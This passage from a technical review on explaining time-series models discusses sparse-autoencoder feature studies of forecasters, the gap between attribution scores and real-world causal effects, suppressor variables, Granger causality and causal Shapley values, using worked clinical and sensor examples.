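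Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, tested features in Chronos-T5-Large, a pretrained forecaster with 710 million parameters and a predecessor of Chronos-2. The encoder, which reads the past values, has 24 layers. At each of several layers, Mishra trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Mishra then set features to zero, singly and together, and measured the rise in the continuous ranked probability score, an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible values:

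| Encoder layer | Median rise, one feature removed | Largest rise, one feature removed | Error as removals grow to 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (early) | 0.95 | 26.3 | from 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 (middle) | 1.26 | 38.6 | from 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 (last) | 2.98 | 11.7 | from 3.62 to 2.73 |

A few features in the middle layer had very large effects, while removing 64 features from the last layer improved the forecasts. Mishra also labelled features by comparing their activity with known properties of artificial series. The most common label was an upward shift in level in the middle layer and seasonality in the last layer. From this, Mishra infers that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising cycles. The inference combines two separate findings, that the middle layer has the largest effects and that the upward-shift label is common there. It would be stronger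 if removing the features with that label worsened the forecasts more than removing others from the same layer.

All 392 removals of a single feature increased the error, which Mishra takes as evidence that the model uses every feature tested. In the last layer, the more likely cause is the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the layer's values, which replaces the real values in each removal. Mishra compared the result with the untouched model, so the measured increase includes this copying error. In a larger test of 200 features in the last layer, each removal raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The error also stayed almost constant, at 3.59 and then 3.58, as the number of features removed together grew to 200. We would expect both results if the imperfect copy caused nearly all of the increase and the individual features hardly mattered. A copying error shared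 by every removal can't explain the differences between features in the middle layer, where the largest effect was 30 times the median.

Liu and Xie (2026) avoid this problem in *TSAE* by comparing the forecast after each removal with the forecast from the complete copy, so both forecasts contain the copying error. They studied PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in patches, on data from electrical transformers. They paired each selected feature with a control that was active about as often but followed the visible shape of the signal less closely. Removing the selected features that all the channels share changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For features specific to one channel, the ratio ranged from 1.06 to 2.97, depending on the data set. Liu and Xie describe these results as the forecast's sensitivity to a particular intervention, not as causal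 effects.

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) also studied PatchTST and found that individual features had little influence on the forecasts. Yıldırım trained a version with a single transformer layer, which came close to the published model's accuracy on most benchmarks. Making the ten most active features five times stronger changed the forecasts by only 0.031 on average, on data with a standard deviation of about 1. But setting all the values to zero in the part of the network that held these features raised the squared error by a median of 6.8 percent, and by 131 percent for the shortest electricity forecasts.

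Yıldırım also compared autoencoders of different sizes. If the network had stored many patterns in the same numbers, which is called superposition, a larger autoencoder should have recovered more of them and preserved the forecasts better. But an autoencoder with eight times as many features changed the forecast error by only 0.2 percent on average. Yıldırım concludes that accurate forecasts on these benchmarks don't require superposition, which may help explain why simple linear models also do well on them.

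These findings are compatible with Mishra's. Yıldırım strengthened features in a small network and measured how far the forecast moved, while Mishra removed features from a far larger one and measured the increase in error. The two studies also worked on different internal values. The small average shift across the test set could still include large effects on a few forecasts, since a feature may matter only during rare events.

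A recognisable pattern is weak evidence by itself. Yıldırım cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found features that looked interpretable even in transformers with random weights. Autoencoder results therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained network, just as heat maps do.

### From features back to time steps

A doctor still needs to know where in the record a feature occurs. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* builds this information into the autoencoder. Each feature has a short list of clinical variables and up to four bell-shaped time windows that mark when it is active. A separate network selects the windows that matter most for a patient's prediction. An ordinary map shades lactate and blood pressure cells separately, but this method can show a single feature that covers both variables from hour 28 to hour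 32 and also occurs in other patients.

The windows show where a feature is active inside the network, where the values for hour 30 may already contain information from hour 10. To find which measurements triggered the feature, an analyst can compute a step attribution for the feature's activity instead of for the final prediction. Removing the feature then shows how much the prediction depends on it. Together, these results give a more specific account than one heat map, but the attribution still needs a baseline or a filler.

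Testing the selected features on patients' records again requires choosing how to remove clinical events. The paper tries deleting them, replacing them with the training median, and replacing them with the same patient's nearest reading of that variable. It uses the nearest reading for its main results because this is the most realistic option. But like Dynamask's blur, this replacement hardly alters a steady channel, so the test can miss a feature that responds to persistently low blood pressure.

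Engineers can also use patching to trace information from a particular hour through the network. An engineer can replace hour 30 in a patient's record with plausible normal readings, run the model on both versions, and copy a component's internal values from the original run into the altered one. If this restores the original prediction, the component must carry information from hour 30, because the two records differ only at that hour. This works only if replacing the hour changes the prediction.

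## Step scores and causes in the world

Replacing the entry for hour 30 in a patient's record and rerunning the network can show that the entry affects the output, which is a causal fact about the model. A doctor may instead want to know what would have followed if something different had happened to the patient at that hour. The two effects can even have opposite signs, because a different event would also have changed the later readings.

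### Editing a dose and giving a different dose

Suppose a patient receives 10 mg of a short-acting drug at 10:00. Each milligram lowers blood pressure by 2 points an hour later, so the 11:00 reading is 80 instead of 100. By noon, half of the effect has worn off. A model forecasts the noon pressure as

f = 0.8 × (11:00 reading) + 0.6 × (dose) + 20

For this patient the forecast is 64 + 6 + 20 = 90, which is correct. The dose has a positive coefficient because a low reading caused by the drug will recover as the drug wears off, whereas the same reading in an untreated patient is more likely to persist.

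| Change | Dose | 11:00 reading | Forecast for noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Set the dose entry to 0 | 0 | 80 | 84 |
| Give no drug | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Deleting the dose entry lowers the blood pressure forecast by 6, but withholding the drug raises it by 10. Occlusion with a filler of zero therefore gives the dose a score of +6, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the drug raises blood pressure.

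Janzing and colleagues distinguish the two by using one symbol for a property of the patient and another for the number entered into the algorithm. These values are normally equal, but an attribution method changes only the number. Computing the effect of that change takes no medical knowledge. The last row of the table does require medical knowledge, because the forecaster uses the 11:00 reading as an input and has no formula for how the drug affects it.

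The calculation also has to allow for differences between patients. If this patient's 11:00 reading had been 83, the extra 3 points would presumably have been there without the drug too, so the untreated reading would have been 103. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) uses this kind of reasoning to explain changes in a system's performance over time. It calculates the part of each value that its equations don't explain, changes an input, and recalculates every variable that depends on that input. This requires a causal graph, which shows what affects what, and an equation for each variable.

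Even the forecast of 100 is only the model's output for a plausible untreated record. It matches what would happen to the patient only if the patterns the model learned still hold when doctors change how they give the drug.

### Confounders and proxies

Those patterns often depend on why doctors acted as they did. Suppose doctors on a ward of 1,000 patients order a lactate test at 3 a.m. for the 100 who look unwell. By morning, 30 of these patients and 45 of the other 900 deteriorate. A model that receives only the time of the test correctly predicts a risk of 30 percent for tested patients and 5 percent for the rest, so the test adds 25 percentage points to the predicted risk.

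The patient's condition is a confounder, a common cause of the test and the deterioration. The timing of the test is a proxy for the doctor's suspicion, which the record doesn't contain. If the hospital started testing everyone at 3 a.m., the model would predict 300 deteriorations, but the true number would still be 75 unless doctors acted on the results. The same caution applies to the warning system that Noori and colleagues studied in Bern, which predicted much higher risk when the last lactate test was recent.

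An input can also be a consequence of the outcome. A model that detects infection may rightly give a high temperature a large score, and a drug that reduces fever will then lower the predicted risk without curing the infection. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) warn in general terms against assuming that changing an input would change the outcome and not only the prediction. They note that researchers have made this assumption when using explanations of intensive care models to look for treatments.

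Under some conditions, changing a model's inputs does reveal real causes. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in a prediction when one input switches between two values and the others stay fixed. They prove that this change is non-zero for direct causes of the outcome, and only for them, if:

- the data include every relevant variable;
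- no input is a consequence of the outcome;
- the variables are independent in the data exactly where the causal graph implies it;
- the model has learned the true probabilities of the outcome given the inputs.

Intensive care records do not meet the first condition, since nobody records everything a doctor notices at the bedside. Cheng and colleagues extend their result to some unrecorded causes, but a proxy for such a cause then also gets a non-zero score. They accept the proxy as a suitable substitute. That is reasonable when an expert is checking whether a model's reasoning is plausible, but not when a doctor is choosing a treatment, because ordering a test, for example, does not change the condition that prompted it.

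The theorem also covers only direct causes. If the drug affected the noon pressure only through the 11:00 pressure, a model that met all four conditions would give the dose a score of zero, even though withholding the drug would still change the noon pressure. When a monitor records vital signs every minute, many effects pass through intermediate readings.

### Suppressor variables

An input can even get credit when it has no relation to the outcome at all. Suppose a sensor has a slowly changing error, called drift, and takes one reading before a signal arrives and another during it:

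x1 = drift, x2 = signal + drift

The task is to recover the signal, which the model f = x2 − x1 does perfectly. If the drift is 3 and the signal is 1, the readings are 3 and 4 and the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the first reading a score of −3 and the second a score of +4. Yet the first reading alone carries no information about the signal. The first reading is a suppressor variable, an input that improves a prediction by removing noise from another input.

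Haufe and others drew attention to this problem in linear models in 2014. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that many methods produce in a similar two-input example. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all give the suppressor a non-zero score, and Shapley values do so with either marginal or conditional replacement. Looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. In the sensor example, this happens if the first reading registers only a third of the drift, because the model then has to subtract three times that reading.

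Conditional replacement fails here because the second reading is ambiguous until the first is known. If the signal and the drift are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, the estimated signal from a second reading of 4 alone is 2. Including the first reading changes the estimate to the correct value of 1. Averaging over both orders of including the readings gives credits of −0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

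Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. They assume blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But if the glucose reading is 133, the probability of diabetes is over 95 percent after 40 grams of carbohydrate and under 5 percent after 80 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets negative Shapley values when the patient ate a lot, which someone could misread as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

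Wilming and colleagues propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. The methods that met this standard in their example all use correlations in the training data. One of them, the pattern method, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. For the sensor, the first reading's covariance is zero because the output contains no drift. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* applies the same idea to brain scans, where head movement can act as a suppressor.

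The original score is still right about the model. The formula x2 − x1 contains the first reading, and changing that reading from 3 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4. An engineer who stopped recording it because it was unrelated to the signal would lose the correction for drift. Haufe and colleagues criticise deletion tests for rewarding methods that highlight suppressors, but this is a fault only if the test is supposed to find inputs associated with the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines influence on the model's decision separately from statistical relation to the target, and argues that an important feature should be statistically related to the target.

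That requirement can rule out inputs that matter only in combination. If the outcome is the XOR of two independent fair coin tosses, neither toss alone is associated with it, so both would have to count as unimportant even though together they determine it. Martin and Haufe also argue that scoring inputs one at a time is not enough, because it misses such combinations.

The sensor example also shows how editing an entry differs from changing an event. If a technician removed the drift itself, the readings would be 0 and 1, and the output would still be 1. Haufe and colleagues note the same invariance in a similar example and say it calls into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

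### Granger causality

Economists and neuroscientists often study influence between time series with a test that Clive Granger introduced in 1969. Series X Granger-causes series Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. Suppose a forecast of heart rate from its own past has a mean squared error of 25, and adding past breathing rates lowers the error to 16. If the improvement is too large to be due to chance, breathing rate Granger-causes heart rate.

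Despite the name, this is a statement about prediction. It differs from a step score and from an intervention as follows:

| Measure | What it describes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Step score | One prediction by one trained model | Outputs with and without an entry |
| Granger causality | The relationship between recorded series | Forecast errors with and without a channel's past |
| Intervention | The process that produces the data | Outcomes with and without an event |

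The 3 a.m. test could Granger-cause deterioration because it improves the forecast, even though ordering it doesn't make patients worse. Step scores can also disagree with Granger causality. A useful channel will have scores near zero if the network hasn't learned to use it. A network may instead rely on a channel that duplicates the target's own past, and that channel will get high scores even though it adds nothing to the best possible forecast.

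The result of a Granger test also depends on which other channels the forecasts include. In the sensor example, adding the first reading to a forecast of the signal helps a great deal if the forecast already includes the second reading, but doesn't help otherwise.

Some methods build a graph of influences from a trained forecaster instead of from forecast errors. *Causal-INSIGHT* (2026) alters a forecaster's inputs and combines the forecaster's responses across channels and times into a graph of delayed effects. It describes the result as the structure "implied by a trained predictor". Like the graph used to define DAG-faithfulness, this structure need not match the causes in the world. *CausalTime* (2023) builds a graph from a forecaster's DeepSHAP scores and states that this is not causal discovery. It then generates artificial series with a known causal graph for testing discovery methods.

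### Adding a causal graph to Shapley values

If an analyst already knows the causal graph, the attribution can take it into account. *Causal Shapley Values* defines the value of a set of known steps S as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means that someone sets those steps to their values, instead of merely observing them. The missing steps then take the values that would follow from this intervention according to the graph. In the drug example, setting the dose to 10 lowers the 11:00 reading to 80, but setting the reading to 80 does not change the dose that the patient received an hour earlier.

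The table compares the credits for the drug example, using an untreated patient as the reference instead of the average patient:

| Method | Credit to dose | Credit to 11:00 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | +6 | −16 |
| Causal Shapley values, all orders | −2 | −8 |
| Causal Shapley values, causes first | −10 | 0 |

Adding the dose first lowers the forecast from 100 to 90, a change of −10. Adding the reading first lowers the forecast to 84, and adding the dose then raises it by 6. The dose's two changes average −2. The method can also split this average into a direct effect of +6 and an indirect effect of −8 through the reading.

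Only the last row gives the dose the full effect of giving the drug. A causal Shapley value is therefore not in general the effect of a treatment, even when the graph and the model are correct. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) gives the example of a tax cut that raises disposable income and therefore consumer spending, and suggests that causal Shapley values would credit the tax cut as the root cause. But in a model that adds up its inputs, averaging over all orders would give the tax cut only half the credit for an effect that passes entirely through income.

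The same model and data can give different credits under different causal graphs. In an earlier example, the model was f = x2, the second step was 0.9 times the first plus noise, and the values were 2 and 1.5. If the first step causes the second, the causal Shapley values are 0.9 and 0.6. If a hidden common cause produces the correlation, they are 0 and 1.5, because setting the first step would not change the second. Time order rules out an effect of the later step on the earlier one, but not a hidden common cause.

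Several methods use time order as their main causal information. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) computes causal Shapley values for simulated patients with poor mobility. It places the lagged variables first, then age and nutrition, and then health. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) explains a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 steps. It uses conditional replacement and always adds earlier steps first. The credit falls about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values are much more even across the recording.

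Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a recording is either all seizure or all normal. The early steps score highly because they are the first to show which it is, not because they caused the seizure. Adding the steps in reverse order would probably shift the high scores to the last steps. Each score can still usefully be read as the accuracy gained by adding that step. Frye and colleagues confirmed this by training separate networks on progressively longer opening segments of the recordings. The networks' accuracies closely followed the running total of the scores.

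They also warn that incorrect causal knowledge cancels the benefit of the method. Even an assumption that looks harmless can change the credits. *Causal Shapley Values* considers a network that computes XOR, where each input gets a credit of 1/4 when the output is 1. If causes are always added first, declaring that the first input comes before the second, with no effect on it, changes the credits to 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second.

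*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) applies Shapley values to the real outcome instead of a model's output. It explicitly assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph and can calculate every required effect from the available data. The graph may include hidden common causes as long as these effects can still be calculated. Every combination of values must also have some chance of occurring. A hospital that always gives a drug when blood pressure falls below 60 would violate this assumption, because its records contain no untreated patients with pressure that low.

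When the graph is unknown, *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates it with the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if they are independent once certain others are known. This replaces expert knowledge with further assumptions. In its standard form, the algorithm assumes no hidden common causes, so if the 3 a.m. test and the deterioration share one, it could draw an arrow from the test to the deterioration.

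Even with a correct causal graph, scores that explain a model can assign relevance to suppressors. Martin and Haufe show that causal Shapley values still give carbohydrate a negative relevance in the breakfast example, because the classifier subtracts its effect. Their method, cc-Shapley, drops the classifier and measures how much information each variable gives about the outcome itself. It observes the variable of interest but sets the others by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose to 133 breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer gives any information about diabetes and scores zero.

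That zero is right about diabetes but would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier needs the breakfast data. The method still gives glucose a positive score. Glucose is a consequence of diabetes in this example, so the score doesn't identify a cause to treat. The method requires a known graph without hidden confounders. It also trains two models for every combination of a variable and a set of others, which would be impractical for hundreds of time steps.

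### A causal claim about lags

Li and colleagues, who published the lag-by-horizon method NVExplain in August 2026, write that their faithfulness metrics "confirm identified lags causally impact predictions". Their main evidence is a replacement test. A forecast step passes if averaging out the top-ranked lags changes it clearly more than control replacements do.

The test supports the claim only if the claim is about effects on the model. Li and colleagues changed the inputs and compared the new forecast with the original, so no confounder could have produced the difference. However, they replaced the lags as a group, so a pass doesn't show that each lag has an effect. The pass rate ranged from 67 to 99 percent across the four data sets, so "confirm" is too strong for some forecasts. Part of the change may come from the network's response to an unrealistic series.

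Replacing a lag with its average provides no evidence about causes in the world, because the test never uses the value that actually followed. Suppose a health agency discovers that it counted 500 flu cases twice last week. Correcting the entry may lower next week's forecast, but it doesn't prevent any infections. A vaccination campaign that prevented 500 cases could lower both the forecast and the number of people who fall ill. Replacing a lag with its average is like correcting the entry, because it changes the model's input without changing how many people get infected.

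Huang and colleagues use more careful wording for ShapeX, which scores segments built around learned patterns. They define the treatment as keeping or masking a segment and the outcome as the classifier's output, and call the score a "model-level" causal effect. To learn whether an earlier dose would change patients' blood pressure, researchers would need evidence from the patients themselves, ideally from a trial that randomly assigns the time of the dose.
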